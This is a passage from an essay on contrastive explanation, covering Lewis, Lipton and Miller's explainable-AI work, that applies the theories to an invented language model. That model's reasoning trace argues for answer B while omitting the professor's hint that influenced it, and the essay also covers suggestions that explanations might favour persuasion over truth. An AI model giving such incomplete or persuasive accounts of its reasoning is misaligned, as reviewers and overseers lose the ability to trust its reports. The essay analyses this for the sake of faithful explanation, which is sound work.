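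Lewis called the strongest true proposition about an event's causal history its whole explanation. Nobody could know or convey that much, and partial information comes in many forms. "Just coincidence" can explain why a CIA man was present when a head of state dropped dead, because it rules out a plot. Even saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" gives a little information. It rules out, for example, the possibility that opium does nothing and the merchants who sell it secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug.

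Lewis then listed the ways in which an act of explaining can be unsatisfactory:

- The information is false.
- There is too little of it, or it leaves open possibilities that are too different from one another.
- It is correct, but the explainer had no good reason to believe it.
- The recipient knows it already.
- It is not the sort of information the recipient most wants.
- It comes in a form that the recipient can't absorb or doesn't believe.
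- It fails to correct a mistake that the recipient started with.

Nothing in this list is specific to explanation. He remarked that it would apply equally well to someone giving information about Melbourne's rail and tram network. He concluded that explanation has no special pragmatics, only the general standards for informing people about something large and complicated. Harding and colleagues oppose this attitude and want to bring communication into the theory itself. They compare philosophers of explanation who study the conventions of conversation to an astronomer who might study the atmosphere to see the stars more clearly.

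Lewis also opposed the idea that explanation comes in standard units. Hempel had compared a vague causal statement to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere, which is useful but is not the treasure. In Lewis's version of the comparison, a shipwreck has scattered the treasure over the sea bed. Nobody will find all of it, but every coin is worth having and is a clue to where others may be. He thought his account was close to Railton's. The main difference is that Railton's full account consists of arguments that include laws, while Lewis's consists of events and the causal links between them.

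### How this differs from van Fraassen's theory

Both sides agree that what one should say depends on the audience. Van Fraassen also allowed that an omniscient being would have all the information needed to answer anyone's question. The two sides disagree about the status of that information and about what the asker's context determines.

| | Van Fraassen | Railton and Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a full explanation before anyone asks? | No, only information that people could use to answer questions | Yes, the ideal text or the whole truth about the causal history |
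| What makes a factor relevant? | The relevance relation in the question, within the limits of accepted science | Its place in the full account |
| When is an answer complete? | When it implies a direct answer to the question | Never in practice, because the full account is too large |
| What does the context determine? | What the question is, and so what counts as an answer | Which part of the full account to tell |

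The third row looks paradoxical, because complete explanations are out of reach on the theory that makes completeness objective but common on the theory that makes it depend on a question. Lewis accepted that they are out of reach. Some questions, such as who committed a murder, can be answered so fully that nothing relevant is left to add. Why-questions can't be, and he saw only a fuzzy line between enough information and too little.

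Van Fraassen's and Lewis's theories are closer on relevance than they look, because for events with causes, much of what van Fraassen described as a change of relevance relation could be a change in which part of one causal history the asker wants to hear about. Van Fraassen said that "we are expecting company" and "the switch is closed" explain the porch light under different relevance relations. On Lewis's theory, the expectation and the closed switch are both in the causal history of the light's being on, and the father wants to hear about one of them. Lewis treated functions similarly. Someone who says that we have lungs because they keep us alive is giving information about the process that produced lungs, which tends to produce organs that sustain life.

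There is still a dispute about when an explanation can be criticized as incomplete. On Lewis's theory, every explanation anyone has given leaves out part of the full causal history, so a critic has to say which part is missing and why someone needed it. The criticism therefore still depends on a reader's needs, even though the omitted part is objectively part of that history.

### One sentence, two questions

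Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) includes a well-known story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest trying to reform Sutton in prison asked him why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocery shops. His answer was true and good enough for the question as he understood it, but it didn't answer the priest's question, and more detail about how much cash banks hold wouldn't have answered it either.

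The same idea can account for some disagreements that seem to be about people's interests. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton takes an example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, in which an Indian peasant explains a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to store enough food. Lipton suggests that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine that year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why India had one rather than other countries. If he is right, some of what looks interest-relative is foil-relative, and the two people need not disagree once they state their foils. Foils do not account for everything on Lewis's list, though, because two people can ask the same contrastive question when only one of them already knows about the drought.

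### Lewis on "rather than"

Lewis thought that an asker uses the contrast in a question to indicate which part of the causal history she wants to hear about. His example is his own visit to Melbourne in 1979. If asked why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, he should answer that Monash University, which is in Melbourne, invited him. He also went because he likes places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains, but this would be the wrong answer because he would have had the same reason for going to any of the other places.

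Lewis held that an answer to "why P rather than Q?" gives information about the causal history of P that would not have applied to the causal history of Q, if Q had happened instead. He applied the same rule to contrasts that a speaker marks by stress. If asked why he *flew* to Brisbane, he would say that he had too little time to take the train, and would not mention his reasons for going there.

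### Lipton's counterexamples

If Oxford had invited Lewis too, the invitation from Monash would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford. But Lipton points out that it would still pass Lewis's test, since it would still be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

The problem is worse when the fact and the foil could both have happened. Smith has paresis and Jones does not, although both had untreated syphilis. Smith's syphilis cannot explain why he, rather than Jones, has paresis. But it still passes the test, because it would not have caused paresis in Jones.

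A natural repair is to compare kinds of cause instead of particular causes, so that the answer must be a cause of a kind that would not have produced the foil. Lipton shows that this rules out too much. If only Monash invites Lewis, the invitation is a good explanation of why he goes there rather than to Oxford. But if he goes only where someone invites him, an invitation would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so the repaired test rules out this explanation.

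Lipton also found a conflict between the test and Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. On that theory, if Lewis had gone to Oxford, the past would have been the same until a small miracle at the last moment. He would have written the same letters and booked the same tickets to Melbourne, then somehow found himself in Oxford. In such a strange case, it is hard to say that his wish to be with friends would have caused the trip to Oxford but the invitation from Monash would not.

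### The difference condition

Lipton instead compares what actually happened in two cases. Under his difference condition, to explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the case of not-Q. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, unless Jones had syphilis too. Similarly, an invitation from Monash explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford, unless Oxford also invited him.

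Lipton modelled the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for the cause of an effect by comparing a case where it occurs with a very similar case where it doesn't. If the two cases differ in only one possible cause, that is a cause of the effect. Mill used this comparison to find causes, while Lipton's condition uses causes to explain the contrast itself. His 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation* defends the more general claim that to explain something is to give its cause. *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation* notes that he meant his account to apply to the way scientists interpret controlled experiments.

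Lipton acknowledged that the condition leaves several things vague. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that doesn't help explain why he chose Monash over Oxford, so the condition needs a rule for which events correspond. Sometimes there is no second case to compare. For example, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there was only one thermometer. Real cases also usually differ in several ways, and the differences may favor opposite outcomes.

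Explanations that cite something that did not happen raise a further difficulty. If a plant died because the gardener didn't water it, it would also have lived if any of countless other people had watered it, but nobody blames them. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, use an amended version of the difference condition to deal with this. Contrasting the dead plant with a neighbour's healthy one selects the gardener's omission, because the healthy plant's gardener watered it, while the other people watered neither plant.

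### Why a contrast can be easier to explain

A cause can satisfy the difference condition without making the fact likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten people with untreated syphilis develops paresis, and nobody else does. Smith's syphilis then gives him a 0.1 chance of paresis, far below the high probability Hempel required.

Suppose exactly one of the two men has paresis. If nothing distinguishes them, each is equally likely to have it. If only Smith had syphilis, he must be the one with paresis. His syphilis settles which man it is, even though paresis was improbable given syphilis. If both had syphilis, the chances are even again, and the syphilis doesn't explain why one man has paresis rather than the other.

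Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap". A deductive explanation of Smith's disease would have to state every condition that mattered, but a contrastive explanation can leave out whatever Smith and Jones have in common. The asker doesn't need to know what those shared conditions are, because the comparison holds them fixed.

Contrastive explanations are also useful for repairs. Suppose a car is belching black smoke and someone receives a complete deductive explanation of why. Many of the causes it lists also make the car run normally, so removing one might just stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to identify the fault.

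A contrastive question can also be harder to answer than the plain one. The usual explanation of why the mercury rose assumes that the glass stayed whole, so it doesn't explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass. Explaining that requires another fact, such as the strength of the glass.

In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) formalize a similar idea in logic, partly inspired by Lipton. They mainly aim to explain the decisions of automatic classifiers, for example why two people with similar backgrounds received different credit ratings. The method looks for the shortest set of three statements, with one true of the first person, one true of the second, and one true of both. The shared statement and a person's own statement must together imply that person's rating, which is a stronger requirement than Lipton's. This suits a classifier that always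 gives the same output for the same input, but the paresis case would have no solution, because nothing known about Smith implies that he would get the disease.

### When a foil is unsuitable

As van Fraassen's presuppositions imply, a contrastive question fails if the foil happened too, for example if Jones also has paresis.

A foil can also be too general. Lipton asks what would have been different if the sprinter Johnson had not won his race. Johnson could have lost in so many ways, and to so many runners, that the question has no definite answer. Naming Christie as the foil narrows the question to how Johnson might have lost to Christie. If Johnson took steroids, this explains why he beat Christie only if Christie did not take them, and it does not explain why he beat another runner who did.

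The opposite problem arises when the foil is specific but the two cases have little in common. A doctor could compare Smith with a child who died without paresis in another country a century earlier. Their histories differ in almost every respect, so the comparison does not single out the syphilis. It is better to compare Smith with somebody who shares most of what the asker wants to set aside.

These points help with a puzzle about Smith and Jones. "Rather than" suggests that only one of the two men could get paresis, but Smith's illness did not protect Jones. Lipton thinks the asker wants to know what would have been different about Smith if Smith had stayed well. Nobody can observe that, so Jones serves as a substitute. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* instead gives a separate explanation of why each man did or did not get paresis, and both explanations use the same link between syphilis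 and paresis. People compare the two men because they often want to know why similar cases turned out differently. On either analysis, Jones is worth mentioning only because his case resembles Smith's.

### Does "rather than" only mean "and not"?

In *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, discussed earlier, Temple (1988) replied to van Fraassen and Garfinkel that "P rather than Q" means no more than "P and not Q". If so, one can answer a contrastive question by explaining P as one would without the contrast, then noting that P ruled out Q. Foils would be a convenience of speech and would need no theory of their own.

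Lipton has two objections to this procedure. It doesn't work for Smith and Jones, because it would be absurd to explain Smith's paresis and add that his paresis kept Jones healthy. It also gives the wrong result when P does rule out Q. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he and Williams excel and Christie does not. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but it won't explain why he won rather than Williams. On Temple's procedure, the altitude would have to explain both or neither, because Johnson's victory ruled out a win by either of the others.

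Temple could drop the idea of ruling out and explain each half of "Smith has paresis and Jones does not" separately. But then a full answer would have to explain why Smith has paresis, including why he is among the one in ten. The contrastive question doesn't require this, which is why people can answer it now.

Temple was right that "Smith rather than Jones has paresis" and "Smith has paresis and Jones does not" are true in the same circumstances. Asking for an explanation of the first is still a different request, because the answer should leave out whatever the two cases share. Philosophers have continued to debate whether the contrast is part of what is being explained or a feature of the conversation around it, and Gijsbers (2018) examines whether the things we explain are contrastive at all. The debate makes little difference to judging whether an answer is adequate, as long as the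 foil is known.

### Contrast and chance

If every event follows from earlier conditions by strict laws, then whatever led to P must have differed somehow from anything that would have led to an incompatible Q. The question "Why P rather than Q?" therefore has an answer, though the difference may be tiny and of no interest to anybody. Lewis and Railton both thought that one can explain a chance event, but not why it happened rather than another possible outcome of the same process. Railton held that if there were a reason for one outcome over the other, the process would not be a chance process. Lewis argued that the same causal history would have come before either outcome, so there is no difference to report.

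Christopher Hitchcock rejected this compromise in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (1999). He argued that anyone who accepts explanations of chance events should also accept contrastive explanations of them.

The invented example supports him. Given that the model answers either B or C, the probability that it answers B is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.25), or about 0.72, with the hint in the prompt, and 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.70), or about 0.22, without it. The hint changes B from the less likely of the two answers to the more likely. It would be odd to accept that the hint helps explain why the model answered B but deny that it helps explain why the model answered B rather than C. The hint also matters when the foil is A, though less, since it raises the probability of B, given that the model answers either A or B, from 0.80 to about 0.93.

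Lewis's own definition of a chance cause also implies that the two answers would not have had exactly the same causal history. He counted one event as a cause of another if the second would have been very much less probable without the first. The hint is therefore a cause of B, which would have been less than a third as probable without it. It would not have been a cause of C, because it made C less probable.

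There are still chance contrasts that nobody can explain, such as why a uranium nucleus decayed at one moment rather than a minute later. In other cases, a factor makes the actual outcome less likely. Railton adapted Cartwright's example of sprayed plants, using milkweed. A healthy plant has a 0.9999 chance of surviving the next day, and the spray cuts this to 0.05. When one sprayed plant survived, Railton counted the spraying as part of the explanation, because a full account of how the plant survived must include it. By van Fraassen's favouring test, the spraying doesn't help explain the survival. The two views can be reconciled if they answer different questions. The spraying belongs in a full account of the plant's survival, but it can't be the reason the plant survived rather than died.

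### What each view implies for a trace

None of these philosophers wrote about language models, but their theories apply to the invented trace, which argues for B without mentioning the professor. On Lewis and Railton's view, a full account of the model's answer already exists. It includes the line about the professor, the training that produced the network, every step of the computation, and the trace itself, because later tokens depend on earlier ones. Anyone who reads the trace therefore sees part of the causal history, whether or not the trace describes the rest correctly.

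If the points in the trace did influence the answer, the trace gives a true but small part of the full account. No readable trace can do more, so incompleteness alone is not a fault. Lewis's list allows more specific criticisms. The trace may omit the kind of information a reader most wants, or it may fail to correct a reader who assumed that only the subject matter counted. The second fault matters because the professor's opinion is part of the causal history even for a reader who never thinks to ask about the prompt.

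On van Fraassen's view, the trace has no full account to sample until someone asks a question. Once the question has a foil, the difference condition can determine which causes an answer needs. Suppose someone asks why the model answered B rather than refusing to choose. The hint may have had little to do with that, and an instruction to pick one of four options may fully explain it. Now suppose the prompt had also said that another, equally respected professor thinks the answer is C. The first professor's opinion would then no longer explain why the model answered B rather than C, just as an invitation from Monash doesn't explain the choice of Monash over Oxford if Oxford has sent one too.

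Lipton's account suggests that even if an answer has an objective causal history, the completeness of an explanation depends on the foil. The foil determines which of the factors that influenced the answer a reader needs to know about. But naming another answer does not always specify the foil. Someone who asks "Why B rather than C?" may be comparing the hinted run with a run without the hint in which the model answered C. The hint is then the obvious difference, and a trace that omits it leaves the question unanswered. The person may instead be comparing two runs with the same hinted prompt, one of which produced B and the other C. Nothing in the prompt can explain that difference, so a trace is not incomplete for failing to explain it.

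## Miller's use of contrastive explanation in explainable AI, 2017 to 2026

The computer scientist Tim Miller argued that AI systems should explain their decisions the way people explain things to each other, and he turned Lipton's difference condition into a formal definition. His examples are small classifiers and planning systems whose workings are fully known. Nobody understands a language model's workings that well, so his definitions can specify what an answer about a trace should contain, but not how to find it.

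### Explanation by intuition

Explainable AI aims to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Research on it flourished in the 1980s, slowed down, and revived in the 2010s. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017, published in a journal in 2019), Miller attributed the revival to ethical concerns and to users not adopting AI applications because they did not trust them. Researchers hoped that people who understood a system would trust it. They worked on explaining medical decisions, justifying the behaviour of autonomous agents and debugging machine learning models.

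Miller complained that most explainable AI research relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. In an earlier study, he had found that a small sample of papers in the field typically did not cite or build on social science. He thought this could lead to failure, because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. He therefore surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other.

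Miller also argued that much of the field was working on causal attribution, the easier part of the problem, by extracting the causes of a decision and displaying them. A user might work out an explanation from this display, but in Miller's view the system has not given her one.

### What the survey found

Miller drew four main conclusions: explanations are contrastive, people select them from a much larger set of causes, citing probabilities matters less than citing causes, and explaining is a social act.

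Miller supported his claim about contrast with both philosophical arguments and experiments. Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. The first group mentioned more features, while the second focused on those that distinguished the category. Lim and Dey found that users of context-aware software often asked "Why not…?" The evidence shows that contrastive questions are common, but not that every why-question is contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also cites, hold that people who ask out of curiosity often want to know how something came about and have no foil in mind.

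The evidence on selection includes a study by Kahneman and Tversky. Participants read a story in which a teenager on drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car and kills him. Denis Hilton later counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in the story, which is a few paragraphs long. In one version Mr Jones took an unusual route home, and in another he left work early. Asked to complete a sentence beginning "if only", participants tended to undo the unusual route or the early departure, depending on which version they had read. When Kahneman and Tversky asked them to imagine being the teenager's family, they more often undid something the teenager had done. The facts were the same, so the reader's point of view affected which cause stood out.

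People also favor deliberate acts as explanations. Hilton and colleagues described an accident caused by ice on a road. Participants thought the source of the water explained the accident best if someone had sprayed the road on purpose, less well if someone had spilled the water, and least well if it came from a storm.

In one study in the survey, Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether what they said was correct) and completeness (whether they identified all the underlying causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the best understanding of the system, but took more effort to use. People liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often when given them. Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to be sound, be complete and not overwhelm the user, though Miller remarks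 that the last conflicts with the other two. The study also qualifies Miller's claim that people rarely expect a complete cause, since a fuller explanation can help when a system has few enough causes to list.

Miller uses the example of a student who asks why she got only 50 per cent in an exam. Telling her that most students scored about 50 per cent won't satisfy her, because that isn't what caused her mark. People may even prefer a less probable explanation. Tania Lombrozo described to participants a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. They tended to choose the single disease even when she gave them figures that made the combination more likely. The tendency was weaker with those figures, and weaker still when she stated the probability of the combination outright, so it was probably due in part to the difficulty of the arithmetic. Probabilities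 can still be evidence for a cause, as they are for the hint in the invented example.

The social finding is based on Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should say what they believe, say as much as is needed and no more, be relevant and be clear. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone at school, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. They told some participants that the partner already knew about George, and others that the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to explain the assault using the information they thought their partner lacked.

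Saying too much can also mislead readers. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, which was either 3 or 31. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later study when the experimenters said they had picked the facts at random, which suggests that people had assumed everything they read was there for a reason. A trace that mentioned the professor once among many paragraphs about the subject matter might therefore lead readers to underestimate the hint's influence, though the experiments tested predictions about people, not explanations by machines.

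### The arthropod classifier

Miller illustrates these ideas with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by five features. He simplified the zoology.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a picture "fly". If the user asks why it chose fly rather than beetle, the program should answer that the animal has five eyes and a beetle has two. The animal's six legs are irrelevant because a beetle also has six. If she asks why it chose fly rather than spider, the six legs are a good answer. If she asks why it chose fly rather than bee, the program should mention the missing stinger or the two wings, since a bee also has five eyes. The picture, the label and the program's calculation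 are the same in all three cases.

Miller also wrote a dialogue in which a user questions the program about a picture it has labelled "spider". She asks why the animal is not a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. She asks why it counted eight legs, and it highlights the legs it counted. She asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it says that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". When she points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, the program replies that its function is only to classify arthropods.

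These questions concern the classification, the counting of legs, the training and the program's purpose. A first answer that covered all of them would have been long and mostly unwanted. The program can be brief because the user can ask again. A language model, however, writes its reasoning trace before any reader has asked about the answer. A reader who asks a follow-up question gets a new text, which may not describe the earlier computation correctly.

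### Structural models and actual causes

Miller's own *Contrastive Explanation* (2021), which shares its main title with Lipton's 1990 paper, defines contrastive answers using structural causal models. These represent causes as variables linked by functions. Miller takes the framework from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A model M has these parts:

- **Exogenous variables:** factors whose values come from outside the model. In the classifier, there is one, the kind of animal in the picture.
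- **Endogenous variables:** factors whose values depend on other variables in the model. In the classifier these are the five features and the output.
- **Functions:** one rule for each endogenous variable, which gives its value once the other variables have theirs. The rule for the output is the table above, with "unknown" for any combination of features that is not in it.

A context u gives every exogenous variable a value, and a model together with a context, (M, u), is called a situation. To work out what would have happened if a variable X had been x, we set X to x, ignore the rule that normally determines X, and recalculate everything that depends on X. This is called an intervention and is written X ← x.

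In this model, the features cause the output, because Miller wants to explain the program's decision and the program decides by counting legs. In nature, an animal's genes make it a spider and also give it eight legs, so having eight legs doesn't make it a spider.

An actual cause of an event φ is a set of conditions X = x that passes three tests:

- **Truth:** X = x and φ are both true in the situation.
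- **Dependence:** there is another value x′ such that, if one set X to x′ and perhaps held some other variables at their actual values, φ would be false.
- **Minimality:** no smaller part of X = x passes the other two tests.

When the program labels a picture of a bee "bee", having six legs is an actual cause of the label, because with any other number of legs the output would have been "unknown". The same is true of each of the other four features.

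Some causes have several parts. Miller adds a checker that compares the program's output with a label written by a person. It passes a picture if the two agree or if either is "unknown". When both are "unknown", changing only one would not make the picture fail, but changing both to conflicting labels would, so the actual cause of the pass is the two values together. Miller calls any part of an actual cause a partial cause.

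### Two kinds of contrastive question

Building on work by Petri Ylikoski, Miller distinguishes two kinds of question that Lipton had treated together. The first is the counterfactual question of why φ happened rather than ψ in a single situation, such as why a thermometer's mercury rose rather than fell. The foil ψ did not happen, and could not have happened along with φ. The second is the bi-factual question of why φ happened in one situation but ψ happened in another, such as Lipton's question about Smith and Jones. Both events happened, so Miller calls ψ a surrogate rather than a foil.

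The answer to either question is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, which gives the values of the same variables in the two cases. For a counterfactual question the pair must satisfy these conditions:

- X = x is a partial cause of φ in the actual situation.
- ψ is false in the actual situation.
- Some change to the variables would produce a hypothetical situation in which X = y is a partial cause of ψ.
- X = x and X = y have nothing in common.
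- X includes as many variables as the other conditions allow.

Lipton's difference condition requires that the two sides have nothing in common. It also applies to bi-factual questions, where X = y must be a partial cause of ψ in the second real situation rather than in an imagined one.

Suppose the user asks why the output for a picture is "bee" rather than "fly". All five features are causes of the output "bee". The output "fly" would have required six legs, no stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and two wings. The bee and the fly have the same number of legs, the same number of eyes and compound eyes, so the difference condition removes those features. This leaves ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩ as the answers. An intervention that removes the stinger and two of the wings confirms them by changing the output to "fly", though either change alone would give "unknown".

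Now suppose the user has two pictures and asks why the program called one "bee" and the other "fly". Each picture already has its own list of features, and comparing the lists gives the same two pairs. The answers have to match here because only one combination of features produces "fly".

The two questions can have different answers when more than one input would produce the foil. Suppose a simplified language model answers B if the prompt says a professor favours B, and answers C if the prompt says the professor favours C or mentions no professor. To explain why the model answered B rather than C, one could contrast the hint for B with either no hint or a hint for C, and both contrasts satisfy Miller's definition. If the question is instead why the model answered B in this run but C in an actual run with no hint, only the contrast with no hint applies.

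Bi-factual questions can also compare two models. A user might ask why an updated classifier gives a different output for the same picture, and the answer would cite the function that changed. As of 2020, Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed bi-factual questions. He also observed that most systems that answered "why not" questions did not identify the difference between the two cases. He argued that giving separate full explanations of the fact and the foil leaves the asker to find the difference.

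Miller's definition gives Lipton's phrase "corresponding event" a clear meaning. Two events correspond when they are different values of one variable. But someone still has to choose the variables. A model of the prompt with one variable for "mentions an authority" will give different answers from one with separate variables for the professor's university and her opinion.

### What the asker already knows

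So far the pair depends only on the foil and the causes. Miller brings in the asker's knowledge when he moves from causes to explanations. Following Halpern and Pearl, he represents it as the set of all contexts that, as far as she knows, could be the real one. An explanation must cite a contrastive cause, and she must be unsure whether that cause is true before she hears the explanation.

In one of Miller's examples, a planning system chooses one action rather than another because one goal was set and a second was not. The contrastive cause includes both facts, but if the asker already knows that the first goal was set, the explanation mentions only that the second was not. In another example, the asker knows enough to work out the answer, so by the definition there is nothing left to explain.

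This separates the foil-relative claim from part of the interest-relative claim. The foil helps determine the contrastive causes, and the asker's knowledge determines which of them she still needs to hear. The definition does not cover an overseer who needs to know something she has not asked about.

Miller assumes that the explainer knows the causal model completely. He likewise says in his survey that an agent explaining its own decision would be certain of the causes. This is reasonable for a program that looks up its decisions in a table. But a language model writing a reasoning trace doesn't have a list of the causes of its answer to select from, and the same network produces both the answer and the explanation of it.

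### Winikoff's trial

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, applied the idea to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are software agents that do have such a list. The agent's program is a tree of goals, with conditions and preferences that determine how it pursues each one, so an explanation can give the actual basis of an action.

In Winikoff's example, an agent that wants coffee can use a staff card in the kitchen, visit Ann's office if she is there, or pay at a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. When the agent is asked why it fetched its own card, its full explanation has six factors: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When it is asked why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, it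 needs only two factors: it had its own card and it preferred to use it.

Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones by generating 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and comparing the two kinds of explanation for every action and every suitable foil. As full explanations grew beyond ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length, so the difference between them increased.

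If the user doesn't state a foil, the method considers every action the agent could have taken instead and includes any factor relevant to at least one of them. Traces also have no stated foil, so a similar rule could count a trace as complete if it gave whatever distinguished the answer from each available alternative. This standard is definite for a multiple-choice question, and the invented trace fails it because it omits the hint, which matters to the contrast between B and C. The standard is less definite for an open-ended request because nobody could list the alternatives.

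Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. Each participant received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none for three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses after removing those from people who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently.

| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
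|---|---|
| Preference | Participants preferred contrastive in two scenarios and full in two, with no significant difference in two |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference |
| Trust in the robot (median, out of 5) | 3.5 with contrastive, 3.0 with full |
| Trust in the drone (median, out of 5) | 3.67 with contrastive, 3.17 with full |
| Feeling of understanding | Higher with contrastive in one scenario of six |
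| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher with contrastive in two scenarios of six |

The differences in trust were significant for both systems. The result for understanding is weak, because six independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about a quarter of the time. The study also measured how well people thought they understood the system, not whether they could predict its behavior.

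A badly chosen foil may explain some of the mixed preferences. In one pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation compared the robot's action with flipping the pancake by throwing it, so it omitted the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants who had not thought of throwing it may have found this explanation irrelevant, and recommends letting users state the foil. Later experiments have tested whether language models can guess a foil that the user leaves unstated.

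More surprisingly, in two of the six scenarios, people who received a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received none. Winikoff describes this as lower trust, but the difference on the trust questions was not significant. Winikoff speculates that long or complex explanations reduce confidence. Explanations may also give people something to disagree with. In those same two scenarios, participants said they preferred full explanations to contrastive ones, so asking people which explanation they like is a poor way to predict how it will affect them.

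### Persuasion and accuracy

An explanation designed to suit its audience might succeed because it is convincing rather than because it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness captures this worry, which applies to some passages in Miller's survey. He writes that if an AI system is meant to win trust, persuading people that its decision is right could sometimes matter more than telling them the true cause. He adds that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the designers want people to "act in some positive way". Elsewhere he suggests that designers who seek trust might give simplicity, generality and fit with the audience's beliefs as much weight as likelihood, or even more.

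Other parts of his work are stricter. He recommends Grice's maxims, which forbid saying what one believes to be false. The survey also distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which argues that a decision was good and need not describe how the system made it. In the structural definitions, only an actual cause can appear in an explanation, regardless of what the audience would like to hear. These constraints answer the objection well when the explainer knows the causes, as Winikoff's agents do. The agents' explanations were accurate by design, so the trial that found higher trust scores could not show whether inaccurate contrastive explanations would have raised trust as much.

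Selecting among true causes can mislead people too. Miller cites Paul Thagard's view that people more readily accept explanations that fit what they already believe. A reader who expects the model to answer on the merits will find a trace about the subject matter natural and a sentence about the professor jarring. If she assumes that the trace contains as much information as she needs, she may conclude that nothing else had much influence on the answer. So a trace written to satisfy her would tend to leave out the hint, even if every statement in it was true.

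Miller later moved away from persuading people to accept a machine's decision. His *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes replacing systems that recommend a decision with systems that help people test their own hypotheses, an approach he calls evaluative AI. The system offers evidence for and against each option and need not recommend one. One reason is that people may rely too much on a recommendation, or distrust it because it leaves them little control. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes such a tool, which shows users the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. Miller still lists contrastive explanation among the methods that can supply evidence, and he still sees a place for recommendations where systems must make decisions at scale.

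Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the approach on people making decisions. Participants who saw evidence for and against hypotheses decided more accurately, and relied less on the system, than those who received recommendations or explanations alone. Participants who saw the evidence were slightly more likely than the recommendation group to rely on the system too little.

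Evaluative AI reduces the incentive to persuade, but it mainly helps people make decisions rather than understand what influenced the system. Evidence about a mole can help a doctor judge whether it is cancerous even if that evidence played no part in the system's output. Someone checking a language model, however, wants to know what influenced its answer. If the trace in the invented example set out the evidence for and against all four options, it could help a student judge whether B was correct without revealing the professor's influence to a reviewer. Miller names verification and regulation as uses of explainable AI beyond decision support, and these require explanations that are accurate about the system.

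## Contrastive questions put to language models, 2021 to 2026

Researchers can measure how part of the input affects a language model's choice between two particular outputs, even without the complete causal model that Miller's definition requires. From 2021 they developed several ways to do this, always stating the foil themselves. Later studies examined what happens when the asker doesn't state the foil.

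### Explaining by contrasting the options

*Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021) used questions with two candidate answers. In one, somebody has a bag of peanuts and raisins, wants a sweeter snack, and eats the ___. In a pilot study, ten people answered 100 questions and explained their reasoning, with no instructions on how to explain it. They explicitly contrasted the two answers in 76 per cent of the questions from Winogrande, which contains fill-in-the-blank puzzles, and in 64 per cent of those from PIQA, which contains questions about practical tasks.

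Paranjape and colleagues turned people's common phrasings into templates, such as "P are ___ while Q are ___", and used two language models to answer each question:

1. The first model, the explainer, reads the question and a template that names both options, without learning which option is right. It fills the gaps, for example with "peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet".
2. The second model, GPT-2 XL, reads the question with each option filled in, together with the explainer's sentences, and chooses the option that gives the more probable text.

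Without extra training, GPT-2 XL answered 54.8 per cent of Winogrande questions correctly on its own and 60.3 per cent when given sentences from the largest explainer. On PIQA, its accuracy rose from 62.6 to 73.4 per cent. Some of the gain could come from extra knowledge stored in the larger explainer, but an explainer half the size of GPT-2 XL produced most of the gain.

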